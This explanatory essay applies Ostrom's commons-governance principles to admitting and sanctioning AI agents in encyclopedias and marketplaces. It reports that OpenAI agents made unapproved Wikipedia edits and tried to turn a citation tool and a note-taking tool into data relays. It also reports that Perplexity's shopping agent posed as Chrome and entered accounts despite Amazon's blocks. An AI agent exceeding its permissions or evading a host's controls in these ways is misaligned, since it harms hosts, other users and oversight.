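# Admitting, monitoring and sanctioning AI agents in shared digital environments

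## How communities govern shared resources, and how AI agents differ from their members

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with little or no human approval of each one. Agents now edit encyclopedias, trade on prediction markets and write software, often alongside other people's agents. A shared digital institution is an encyclopedia, market or forum that agents from several owners use under common rules. Someone has to decide which agents may enter it and what happens to those that misbehave.

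Human communities have faced a version of this task for centuries in managing shared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation canals. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for studying how they did it. Writers on AI have begun to borrow her ideas. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), for example, applies them to training data, models and computing power. But Ostrom's findings come from groups of people, and AI agents differ from people in several respects.

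### Open access and the governed commons

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and that has less left for others after each use. A fishing ground is the standard example. A weather forecast is not a common-pool resource because, although it is hard to keep people from hearing it, hearing it doesn't use it up, so nobody has to ration it. A loaf of bread does get used up, but it isn't a common-pool resource either, because its owner can easily keep others from taking it.

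Suppose ten herders share a pasture and each keeps one cow there. Each cow is worth less as more cows graze. With n cows on the pasture, each is worth 20 − n, so ten cows are worth 10 each and 100 together, which is the most the pasture can give. If one herder adds a second cow, the eleven cows are worth 9 each. That herder's holding rises from 10 to 18, while the other nine herders lose 1 each and the total falls to 99. The next seven herders can each gain by adding a second cow too, though each gains less than the one before. Once they have all done so, there are 18 cows worth 2 each. The pasture yields 36 instead of 100, and every herder, including those who added a cow, has less than the 10 they started with.

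Each herder in the example takes the whole gain from an extra cow and bears only a small part of the loss. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this argument famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons, and many readers concluded that only private ownership or state control could save a shared resource.

Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a pasture without rules, a condition called open access. *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (McGinnis, 2020) explains that when no rule exists, participants may do anything that is physically possible and keep whatever they can obtain and defend. In a governed commons, by contrast, a definite group of users decides who may graze animals and how many, and acts against those who exceed their share. A limit of one cow per herder would bring the example back to 100, but only if the herders could tell who belonged to the group,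 count the cows, and respond to an eleventh cow.

McGinnis warns that people use the word "commons" for several different things. "Common-pool resource" describes the resource itself, while "open access" and "governed commons" describe whether rules govern its use. The same fishing ground can be open access one year and a governed commons the next.

### Eight principles and three levels of rules

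Ostrom and her colleagues gathered case studies of shared resources from around the world, and she first looked for particular rules that the successful communities had in common. She did not find any, because the rules varied too much from place to place. So she moved up a level and asked what kinds of arrangement the long-lived institutions shared and the failed ones lacked. Her answer, in the 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, was a list of eight design principles. In plain words:

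1. Everyone knows who may use the resource, and where the resource begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what users must contribute is in proportion to what they get.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch both the users and the state of the resource, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of the violation. Ostrom's term for this is graduated sanctions.
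6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Governments accept the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource belongs to a larger system, governance has layers, with small bodies inside larger ones.

The Ostrom Workshop, the research centre that Ostrom co-founded at Indiana University, treats the eight principles as "best practices". Its *Ostrom Design Principles* describes them as features of robust institutions that are usually absent from failed ones. Ostrom later thought that "best practices" might have been the better name. The fishers and farmers did not have the eight principles in mind when they built their institutions, and a community cannot simply copy the list and expect to last. Later field studies have mostly, but not uniformly, supported the principles.

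Ostrom also divided rules into three levels according to what they govern. At the operational level, people act under existing rules, such as when they cast a net or open a sluice. At the collective-choice level, they make and change those rules. At the constitutional level, they decide who may take part in making rules and by what procedure.

Wikipedia offers an example of each level. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that it allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and community editors approve them. An approved bot that mends a broken link acts at the operational level. Editors who debate whether to tighten the approval rule act at the collective-choice level. Whether bot operators should have a vote in that debate is a constitutional question. Disputes can also move between levels. McGinnis notes that participants who fare badly in one arena often try to take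 the matter to another. For example, the operator of a rejected bot might lobby for a different approval rule.

### What agents share online

Content is only part of a shared digital resource, according to Garrido-Merchán, who draws on later work by Ostrom and Charlotte Hess. Reading an online encyclopedia article or copying a dataset does not diminish it, whereas grazing diminishes a pasture. But people have to curate, document and host the content, and their labour and machines are limited.

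Reviewers' time is the clearest case of a shared resource, because an hour that a volunteer spends on one agent's edits is unavailable for anyone else's. The same is true of server capacity once the machines are busy. The reliability of a knowledge base and the trust that people place in accounts fit the definition less neatly, because agents degrade them rather than use them up. One invented citation makes the whole encyclopedia a little less reliable, and a series of accounts that pose as people makes everyone warier of honest newcomers. A host can count requests and hours, but reliability and trust are much harder to measure.

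In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, disclosed an incident in which several of these resources were at stake. According to Greig, the foundation's investigators found that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits without the required approval. In some of these edits, the agents tried to turn a citation tool into a relay for fetching data from other sites. They also tried, without success, to use a public note-taking tool in the same way. The foundation thinks the agents may have contributed to disruptions of its sites. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) quotes the foundation as "deeply concerned" about the effect of rogue agents on platforms like its own.

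Such a case involves four roles. The agent takes the actions. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can stop or change it. The model provider trains and supplies the AI model the agent runs on. The host runs the shared institution and controls its machines. In Wikimedia's account, OpenAI was both operator and model provider, and the foundation was the host. Often a different party fills each role. For example, a travel agency might run a booking agent on a model from Google, in a marketplace that belongs to a third company.

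It is not obvious whether an AI agent or its operator counts as the member of a community. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that the answer depends on the agent's autonomy. Conventional trading programs carry out fixed strategies, so the paper treats a stock exchange full of them as a society of trading firms. Agents that reason and choose for themselves could be members in their own right, provided they also have their own objectives, common rules and sustained interaction on a large scale. Lee and colleagues think no existing system yet meets all of those conditions. A host may therefore need some rules for agents and others for operators.

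### How agents differ from the members of a commons

The people in Ostrom's cases each had one body and usually one name, and they expected to meet again. Agents differ from them in at least five ways. Each difference is a reason to test her principles on agents before relying on them, but none refutes the principles. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney, 2026) makes a similar point about economic institutions, which all developed around a single kind of participant. A search for institutions that suit agents may find forms that no human society has tried. It may also keep finding familiar ones, which would suggest that they work for reasons more fundamental than human limitations.

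The most obvious difference is that an operator can copy, rename or replace an agent. A fisher who loses the right to fish cannot return the next morning as somebody else, but an operator whose agent loses its account can start an identical agent under a new name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes creating a new instance of a model as "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or forming a new company. This figure is not a measurement, but the difference is plainly large, and it also makes it easy for one operator to pose as many participants, which is known as a Sybil attack. The opposite problem arises when an operator puts a new model behind an old account, because the new model inherits a good record it did not earn.

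Copying even makes it unclear how many members there are, and the first principle depends on knowing that. Gurney shows this with a small simulation in which sixteen route-planning providers, together with sixteen exact copies of their planning skill, completed 64 tasks for eight customers. Under one set of rules, each copy was a new supplier, and the market ended with 40 participants. Under another, the original providers licensed out the copied skill, temporary workers without accounts did each task and then disappeared, and the market had 24 participants. Under a third, each copy was a successor that shared its original's obligations, and the market again had 40. The technical work was identical in all three runs, so only the rules determined who counted as a participant, who owed what and who got paid. Every task succeeded, however, so the simulation doesn't show which way of counting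 would survive abuse.

The count matters for penalties too. Arbel and colleagues imagine twins, Anna and Betty, in a town that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins don't care which of them succeeds, punishing only one will deter neither. Copies of an agent could resemble either pair of twins, and a host may not know which.

Graduated sanctions also rely on memory, since a mild first penalty is partly a warning, and some agents keep no record of it. An agent may exist for a single task, as Gurney points out, and its designer can separate its memory from its identity. If a host suspends an agent for a day after a careless edit, the operator's next run may contain no record of the suspension. The penalty then keeps the agent out for a day but does not otherwise affect its conduct. Other agents do keep notes, and some that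 Wikimedia linked to OpenAI wrote theirs in the foundation's own note-taking tool. Whether a warning carries over therefore depends on how the operator has set up the agent, which the host usually cannot see.

A village also benefits from having members who make different mistakes, while agents that run on the same model tend to make the same ones. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten agents on one small language model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two agents' errors, written ρ, was about 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 would mean the agents always erred together. N such agents are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, which for ten agents is 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Adding agents barely helps, because this number can never rise above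 1/ρ, and the measured value stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 for groups of five to forty agents.

Agents on different models did better in the same study, with a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them were worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. These were small models, and the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have exaggerated the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. That range probably overstates how alike the models are. The errors are gaps between forecast and outcome, so any two forecasters, human or machine, will miss in the same direction when an event surprises them both.

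Even a moderate correlation would matter to a shared institution. If five agents approve an edit, their approval may count for little more than one agent's, and an agent that monitors others on the same model may miss the violations they are prone to commit. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that one hostile prompt or unusual case can make all such agents fail at once, while their agreement makes the result look reliable. If a thousand agents break the same rule in the same minute, the host has to decide whether to treat the violations as separate offences or as the result of a single fault.

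Agents are also fast and cheap to run. A farmer who steals water can take only what a ditch will carry before a neighbour notices. An agent that makes one edit a minute makes 1,440 in a day, and a volunteer who needs three minutes to check each edit would take 72 hours to review them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that even a single agent working at machine speed already exceeds what the person responsible for it can supervise. An agent can also create other agents without registering them, whereas a company must register a subsidiary. Speed can also help the host, because software can log and check every action on a server, which no village could do for its canals.

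The remaining difference may make governance easier. The users in a fishery largely answer for themselves, whereas an agent works for an operator who benefits from what it does and can change its instructions. The operator remains after a particular copy of the agent is gone, so a penalty can still affect the operator even if the agent doesn't remember it or escapes it under a new name. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Operators may be insolvent, hard to find or beyond the reach of the courts, and even a careful one cannot foresee every decision an agent will make. Operators also have some reason to prefer that nobody can trace their agents to them. If no record links an agent to its operator, the host must establish the link before it can hold anyone responsible.

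## What field studies and laboratory experiments show about boundaries and sanctions

Japanese mountain villages gave rights and duties in the common forest to households rather than to individuals, so each household answered for its members. Ostrom drew her principles from cases like this one, and other researchers have since tested them on further cases and in the laboratory. The results support clear membership and accountable monitors more strongly than graduated penalties.

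### Two governed commons

In the early 1970s, about 100 fishers in Alanya, a town on Turkey's southern coast, were competing for the best places to set their nets, and some of their quarrels turned violent. Ostrom (1990) describes the system that members of the local cooperative worked out over the next decade by trial and error. Each September the fishers listed who was eligible and named the usable fishing spots, which they spaced so that one net did not block the fish from the next. They then drew lots for a starting spot. Every boat moved one spot each day, east until January and then west until May, to match the migration of the fish. This gave every boat the same chance at the best spots. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University, records 34 spots for 37 boats in 1983, so three boats at a time had to wait.

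All licensed fishers were eligible, whether or not they belonged to the cooperative. In practice the boundary was narrower, because a fisher had to accept the agreement and know where the named spots were. According to SES Library, only people who had apprenticed in the fishery, as hired crew or as relatives or friends, knew this.

Monitoring took almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there early in the morning and would find anyone who had taken it. The others would back the rightful user because they wanted the same protection when they had good spots. Ostrom reports that the fishers dealt with the few violations at the local coffeehouse. SES Library reports harsher sanctions, including social pressure, exclusion from later lotteries and sometimes threats of violence. The agreement was not legally binding, although the fishers left a copy with the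 mayor and the police every year.

Kaivanto (2018) argues that a lottery for fishing spots enforces itself only where the spots differ little in yield. Where they differ a lot, a fisher who draws a poor spot has reason to cheat, and the community needs some further arrangement. Alanya's daily rotation may have been enough, since nobody kept a poor spot for long. But the records cover the 1970s and 1980s, and SES Library found no later data on the system.

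The Japanese villages of Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka regulated their forests and mountain meadows for several centuries, according to Ostrom's account, which relies on research by the political scientist Margaret McKean. The right to use the commons belonged to households, so a family gained nothing by having more members. Each village kept a register of its households, and a household could not split into two without the village's permission. This prevented a simple form of Sybil attack, in which one family claims several shares by posing as several families.

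The villages also made violations easy to recognise by closing the mountain except on set days, so anyone on it at another time was obviously breaking the rules. Most villages hired "detectives", who patrolled daily on horseback in pairs. Some rotated the job among all eligible men, and one relied on reports from anyone who saw a violation.

A detective might demand only some cash and sake for an occasional violation, and was allowed to keep them. The offender also lost the harvest and had to pay the village a fine to get tools and horses back. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, depending on the offence, the offender's past behaviour and how quickly they made amends. In the worst cases the village ostracised or banished people.

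The villages also sometimes adjusted penalties to the circumstances. A detective in Hirano once found thirty people cutting poles on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They needed the poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening day too late. The village still fined them, but as a donation to the school instead of the usual sake. McKean found no Japanese commons that suffered ecological destruction while it was still a commons.

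Ostrom's Swiss cases include a rule that was easy to check. In some Alpine villages, farmers could send only as many animals to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A neighbour who knew the size of a farmer's herd and hay barn could judge whether the farmer had kept to the limit. In Törbel, whose residents signed formal articles of association in the late fifteenth century, tight controls prevented overgrazing and the land stayed productive for centuries. Overuse occurred in a few places where the rules on entry and use were too weak, or where several villages shared a pasture without common rules.

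### A review of 91 studies

We cannot tell from a few successful villages whether their rules made them successful, because failed villages may have had the same rules. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) covered both successes and failures. It scored 91 studies published after Ostrom's book from 1 (highly unsupportive of her principles) to 5 (highly supportive). The average score was 3.73. Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, while each kind of empirical study averaged between 3.50 and 4.04. Much of the criticism therefore came from theory rather than fieldwork.

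Cox and colleagues then coded 77 cases from the detailed studies. They recorded whether the community had managed its resource well over the long term or had clearly failed, and whether each principle was present or absent. If a study didn't address a point or was ambiguous about it, they left the entry blank, so the number of usable cases varies by principle. They also split three of the eight principles in two, which gave eleven in all.

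| Principle | Usable cases | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary around the users | 63 | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundary around the resource | 42 | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 30 | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 22 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users take part in changing the rules | 49 | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
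| Monitors are present | 63 | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 38 | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 36 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick and cheap settlement of disputes | 42 | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts the right to organise | 51 | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Governance in layers | 51 | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

For all eleven principles, success was more common in communities where the principle was present. The association was statistically significant at the 5% level for every principle except layered governance. To compare the principles, Cox and colleagues divided the number of cases that fitted each principle by the number that did not. A case fits if the community had the principle and succeeded, or lacked it and failed. For user boundaries, 31 + 22 = 53 cases fitted and 8 + 2 = 10 did not, a ratio of 5.3.

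Accountable monitors had the highest ratio, 11.7, compared with 3.8 for the presence of monitors alone. Two forests in Nepal illustrate the difference. In one, local households hired, paid and supervised two guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards and the users had no say over them. By the end of the study, people were beginning to take too much wood from that second forest.

Graduated sanctions ranked near the bottom, at 2.3, possibly because a coder who looks only for a formal rule cannot tell whether it is enforced. In one study in the review, three Indian forest communities all had graduated penalties in their formal rules, but only the successful one strictly applied them.

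Ostrom's first principle combined a boundary around the people with a boundary around the resource. Cox and colleagues recommended splitting it into two principles because each boundary contributed separately to how cases turned out. The evidence was also much stronger for the user boundary, at 5.3, than for the resource boundary, at 2.2. The first principle had drawn more criticism than any other, mostly from scholars who thought it too rigid. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, use overlapping zones and negotiate access as the need arises. Several of these critics wanted more fluid boundaries, but not open access. The host of an online encyclopedia would set a user boundary by deciding which agents may edit, which the field evidence supports more strongly than setting a resource boundary by deciding which pages, servers and reviewers' hours the rules protect.

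Cox and colleagues tested each principle separately, but a community adopts several at once. In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) examined combinations of principles in 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Clear user boundaries were especially important where the resource moves, as fish do, and monitoring was more important where it stays in place, as in a forest. Rules suited to local conditions, and benefits in fair proportion to contributions, were important in all three settings. The right combination therefore depends partly on the resource, and the study did not cover digital resources.

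### What the field studies cannot settle

The cases are ones that researchers chose to write about, not a random sample of communities, and Cox and colleagues coded each case from the researcher's own statements. The 31 successes out of 39 should therefore not be read as the odds that a new community with clear membership will succeed. Somewhat reassuringly, researchers who never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them at least as much as those who set out to assess them. The average scores were 3.97 and 3.60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

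Cause and effect are hard to separate in field studies. A study of 95 forest communities in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without them. The researchers concluded that villagers hired guards because the forest was already in trouble. But another Indian study found that forests were in better condition the more months a guard had worked. Something else could also produce both good rules and good results. Some scholars argue that people in the successful communities in Ostrom's book were vulnerable to one another, and that this made it possible for the communities both to adopt the principles and to last. If they are right, a host that copies the rules may not get the same results unless its participants also depend on one another.

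Most of these communities were also small, and their members needed the resource. Cox and colleagues did not test the principles on large systems and were unsure whether they apply at every scale. Several studies in their review found that cooperation weakened as communities became more connected to outside markets, apparently because members came to depend less on the shared resource. Many operators of AI agents depend little on any one environment from the start, because a company whose agent loses access to one marketplace can often send it to another.

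A boundary can also protect a resource by keeping poorer people out. In Dutch commons, the right to use the land usually came with owning or renting particular farms. Some Swiss communities gave underprivileged residents, the *Hintersassen*, limited or no rights to the forests and pastures. Some Japanese villages gave almost every household rights to the commons, but others gave them to fewer households. Cox and colleagues counted a case as a success if it achieved good long-term environmental management, so a community could qualify even if its neighbours went without firewood. The evidence therefore shows only that boundaries work for the resource and for the people inside.

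### Experiments on agreements and punishment

An experimenter can address some of these problems by changing the rules for otherwise similar groups. Paterson (2023) tried this with Ostrom's principles, using an adapted version of the board game Catan. The shared resource almost always collapsed completely when three groups played without the principles, but not when the principles were in place. Paterson found no earlier experiment that had varied the principles this way. The result is encouraging, but three groups are too few for it to be strong evidence.

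Most laboratory work has studied agreements and punishment rather than the full list. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992), groups of eight people repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared pool. The return on each investment fell as the group invested more, just as each cow in the earlier example was worth less on a crowded pasture. The researchers measured success by the group's net yield as a share of the most it could have earned from the pool.

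Groups that could neither talk nor punish earned about a fifth of the maximum. A single chance to talk raised this to a little over half, and repeated talks raised it to nearly three quarters. Groups that could not talk, but whose members could pay a fee to fine one another, earned more than a third of the maximum before fees and fines but only about a tenth after them. Groups that talked once and chose to adopt a system of fines did best. They kept about nine tenths of the maximum after fees and fines, partly because they rarely needed to fine anyone.

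After subtracting what the groups paid to punish, punishment without an agreement left them worse off than doing nothing, while agreements without punishment did fairly well. Ostrom's *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions* draws the same contrast from a wider set of experiments, in which people overharvested when they decided anonymously and without communicating, but not when they could talk face to face. The nine-tenths result calls for some caution because the groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

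Punishment alone works better in a related game about contributions. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) gave each of four people 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributed everything, each person ended with 32 tokens, but each could earn more by free-riding because a contributor lost 0.6 on every token. Without punishment, contributions fell steadily over ten rounds. When people could pay to reduce one another's earnings, contributions rose, and in groups that stayed together they came close to the maximum. People punished free-riders even when the groups changed every round and the punisher could expect no later benefit.

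Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose between a community whose members could punish and reward one another and one without sanctions. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. By the end, nearly everyone had moved there and was contributing almost everything, while cooperation in the other community had collapsed. The sanctioning community let anybody in, and most newcomers quickly adopted its habits. Good enforcement may therefore reduce the need for strict entry rules, although each newcomer in this experiment had only one identity and could not escape a penalty by returning under another name.

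People sometimes punish those who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports on a game played in 16 cities around the world, in which players contributed to a shared pot and could punish one another. In cities such as Boston and Melbourne, players mostly punished those who had contributed less than they had. In others, including Athens and Muscat, many also punished those who had contributed more, and the ability to punish raised cooperation much less. Punishing high contributors was more common in societies with weak civic norms and weak rule of law. Letting every member punish others is therefore risky when the host does not know the members' norms.

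It also helps to tell people why they are being punished. *Punish and Voice* compared groups whose members could send messages about what people ought to contribute, groups that could punish, and groups that could do both. Toward the end of the period when groups had these powers, average contributions were 9.9 with messages, 10.7 with punishment and 14.5 with both, though the statistical evidence for the difference was weak (p = 0.07). After the experimenters withdrew the powers, contributions in the groups that had only punished fell to 3.8, the lowest of the three, while the groups that had used both still contributed 9.1. People who were fined and told why seem to have learned a norm that they kept following after the fines stopped.

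People left to themselves often do not set up enforcement. In *Learning from regulatory failure*, DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2024) had 72 groups manage a shared resource. Nearly all of them agreed on a conservation plan, but only a third adopted any way to enforce it. Those that did harvested more, with a median of 398 tokens against 358. The nine groups that coordinated their punishments did best, but groups again chose their own system, so the system may not have caused the difference. DeCaro and colleagues also found that a voluntary agreement could quickly produce moderate cooperation, which kept the group from discovering how much better it could do with enforcement.

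People often prefer to delegate punishment when given the choice. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants chose to pay for a common punisher rather than punish one another directly, even though the punisher cost money when there was nobody to punish. This preference depended on also punishing people who cooperated but did not help pay for enforcement. In *State or Nature*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2014) found that formal penalties designed by the participants were popular and efficient when they had no up-front cost.

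### Graduated and flat penalties

There is less evidence for graduated sanctions, which start small and increase, than for having sanctions at all. Much of it comes from field cases in which graduated sanctions were one feature among many. The largest historical comparison, *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021), found few of them in the written rules of 24 long-lived commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England, some with records spanning more than six centuries. Fewer than half of the Dutch and Spanish rule-making decisions included any sanction, compared with 79% of the English ones. Graduated sanctions made up about 7% of the Dutch total, 1% of the Spanish and none of the English.

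Where the Dutch commoners did use graduated sanctions, the scales were simple. In 1621 the commoners of Exel set a fine of 6 stuivers for each sheep over a member's limit. The fine doubled for a second offence, and the commoners would decide the penalty for a third when it happened. At Coevorden, owners had to have their animals branded before putting them on the common. An owner who failed to do so paid 1 daalder, then another if the animals were still unbranded eight days after a further warning, and finally lost the animals.

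Other rules varied the penalty with the circumstances. About 27% of the Spanish penalties depended on factors such as the time of day or the offender's status. A Dutch common fined people 2 goudgulden for grazing sheep in a protected marsh, and fined the sworn officials four times as much for failing to report it.

De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated penalties were less important than Ostrom suggested, and that people who made their own rules needed fewer penalties of any kind. Their evidence shows that a commons can last for centuries with few graduated penalties in its written rules. It is weaker on daily practice, because a quiet word or a demand for sake leaves no record in the archives. The sample also contains no commons that failed early, so it cannot show whether graduated penalties improve the chance of survival. Some of the contrast with England may arise because the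 English rules come from court records.

Game theory gives one reason to start with small penalties. Theorists often assumed that a group could sustain cooperation only by threatening to end it for good after a single violation, a strategy called the grim trigger. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) points out that one false report is then enough to destroy cooperation. A graduated penalty, S = f(n), instead increases with n, the number of violations on a user's record, so one mistake does limited damage.

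Permanent bans have the same weakness. Suppose a monitor wrongly reports an honest user in 2% of rounds, at random. Over 50 rounds, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A host that bans users after one report would expel most of its honest members, while one that waits for a third report would expel about 8% of them. But this supports leniency towards early violations, and a small fixed fine would be just as forgiving. The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If a detector wrongly flags something an honest user does every day, that user will soon reach a third report too.

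*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2023) reports the most direct comparison, a single laboratory experiment in which people used a shared resource under either strict penalties or penalties that grew with a person's history of violations. Graduated penalties led to more cooperation later in the game. Some results also favoured groups that chose their own type of penalty over groups that had one imposed on them. The experiment is good evidence that graduated penalties can work better among people, but it needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the advantage.

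Computer simulations differ on whether graduated sanctions work best. *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024) found that a simulated planner searching for good policies arrived at graduated sanctions. *Strict or Graduated Punishment* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) found that the strictest penalties produced more cooperation when players interacted only with their neighbours (0.99 out of 1, against 0.71 under graduated penalties), but that graduated penalties produced more when players mixed at random (0.82 against 0.49). In this second model, "graduated" means that the penalty grows with how far a player's contribution falls short, so the results apply to the seriousness of a violation and offer no guidance on repeated ones.

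Iwasa and Lee's model adds a condition, given in the title of their paper, *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*. Differences between people might matter because the same heavy fine could ruin one household in a village and hardly trouble another, while a graduated scale lets the village start gently and raise the penalty only for those who keep breaking the rules. Copies of one AI agent differ far less than villagers do, so this reason for graduated penalties is weaker for them. It may still hold for their operators, who range from students to large companies.

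## Deciding what is protected and who may exclude agents

Clear user boundaries were among the best supported of Ostrom's principles in the field studies. Villagers could see the forest or pasture that a boundary protected. The host of a website has to work out what to protect, because different acts on the same site use up different things. The host also needs the authority to keep an agent out, even when one of the host's own customers has sent it. US courts have been considering that authority since Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025.

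### Boundaries around acts

An online marketplace where small sellers list goods might let customers send agents to shop. If its servers can answer 1,000 page requests a second and each person opens a page every ten seconds, the site can serve 10,000 people at once. An agent that opens five pages a second to compare prices uses as much capacity as 50 people, so 200 such agents would use all of it. If the marketplace limited each agent to a page every ten seconds, an agent would use no more capacity than a person. The marketplace could then let agents read pages without asking who runs them, unless one operator sent a great many.

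A limit on page requests does not stop an agent from ordering the wrong sofa, which the seller then has to collect, or agents from buying every ticket to a concert in the first minute. These acts need separate conditions, which the marketplace might set as follows.

| Act | What it uses up or endangers | Condition of entry | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public listings | Server capacity | No more pages a minute than a person opens | Nobody in advance |
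| Copy the whole catalogue | Server capacity | Agreed hours and a fee | Host |
| Read a customer's past orders | The customer's privacy | Read-only access that the customer can withdraw | Customer |
| Post a review or message a seller | Readers' trust and sellers' time | A label showing that an agent wrote it, and a daily limit | Customer and host |
| Reserve scarce goods | Goods that other customers want | One short reservation per customer | Customer and host |
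| Buy | The customer's money and sellers' time on returns | A spending limit | Customer and host |
| Transfer a balance to a new bank account | Money that is hard to recover | The customer confirms each transfer | Customer and host |

The conditions are stricter when mistakes would be more damaging or harder to undo. The host has a say when an act can harm people other than the customer who sent the agent.

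Real hosts already separate some of these acts. Amazon lists unwanted automated visitors in its robots.txt, a public file that most websites keep for this purpose. According to Modern Retail (2025), Amazon first listed the OpenAI program that collects text for training models, and later added the one that fetches live pages to answer a ChatGPT user's question. Each program has its own entry, so another site could admit one and refuse the other. These entries are not legally binding (EMARKETER, *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*), and a program can ignore them.

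American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* gives the example of the brokerage Robinhood's accounts for agents. These accounts keep the agent's funds apart from the customer's other money, limit what the agent can do and include a switch that stops it. The customer still bears the risk of a loss, but the separate account limits its size.

An ordinary password does not separate acts in this way. A customer who gives an agent a password to check on a delivery also gives it the power to spend money. A host that wants to allow some acts but not others therefore has to build a form of access with fewer rights. It also has to watch for tools that agents can put to other uses, such as the Wikipedia citation tool that OpenAI's agents tried to turn into a relay for fetching data.

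### The user's permission and the host's

Ostrom distinguished the right to use a resource from the right to decide who else may use it. An Amazon customer has the right to use Amazon's store. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about whether a customer who sends an agent is exercising that right or letting someone else use the store.

According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity holds that an agent inherits its user's permissions, while Amazon holds that an outside agent must identify itself and accept the host's decision. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, reports that Perplexity compared its assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. If the assistant is like a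 browser, only the customer has entered the store, but if it is like a human shopper, another company has sent someone in, and a shopkeeper would normally have a say in whether to admit them.

The case for letting customers decide which agents act for them is strongest where their own orders and money are at stake. A host that could veto any software might also ban the screen readers that blind customers rely on. But a customer cannot consent on behalf of other people, such as other users when the agent slows the site, or a seller who has to pay for a return. The host has a better claim to decide whether to allow acts that affect these people, provided it is acting on their behalf.

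### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon objected to Perplexity's shopping agents before Comet existed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed to stop using them about a year before the lawsuit, then started again when it released Comet. According to a timeline by the legal technology company HaystackID, Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September 2025 and sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October. Amazon also tried technical blocks, which failed. Perplexity responded with a blog post titled "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

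Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, alleging that Comet logged into customers' accounts with their permission but not Amazon's, and presented itself to Amazon's servers as Google Chrome. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

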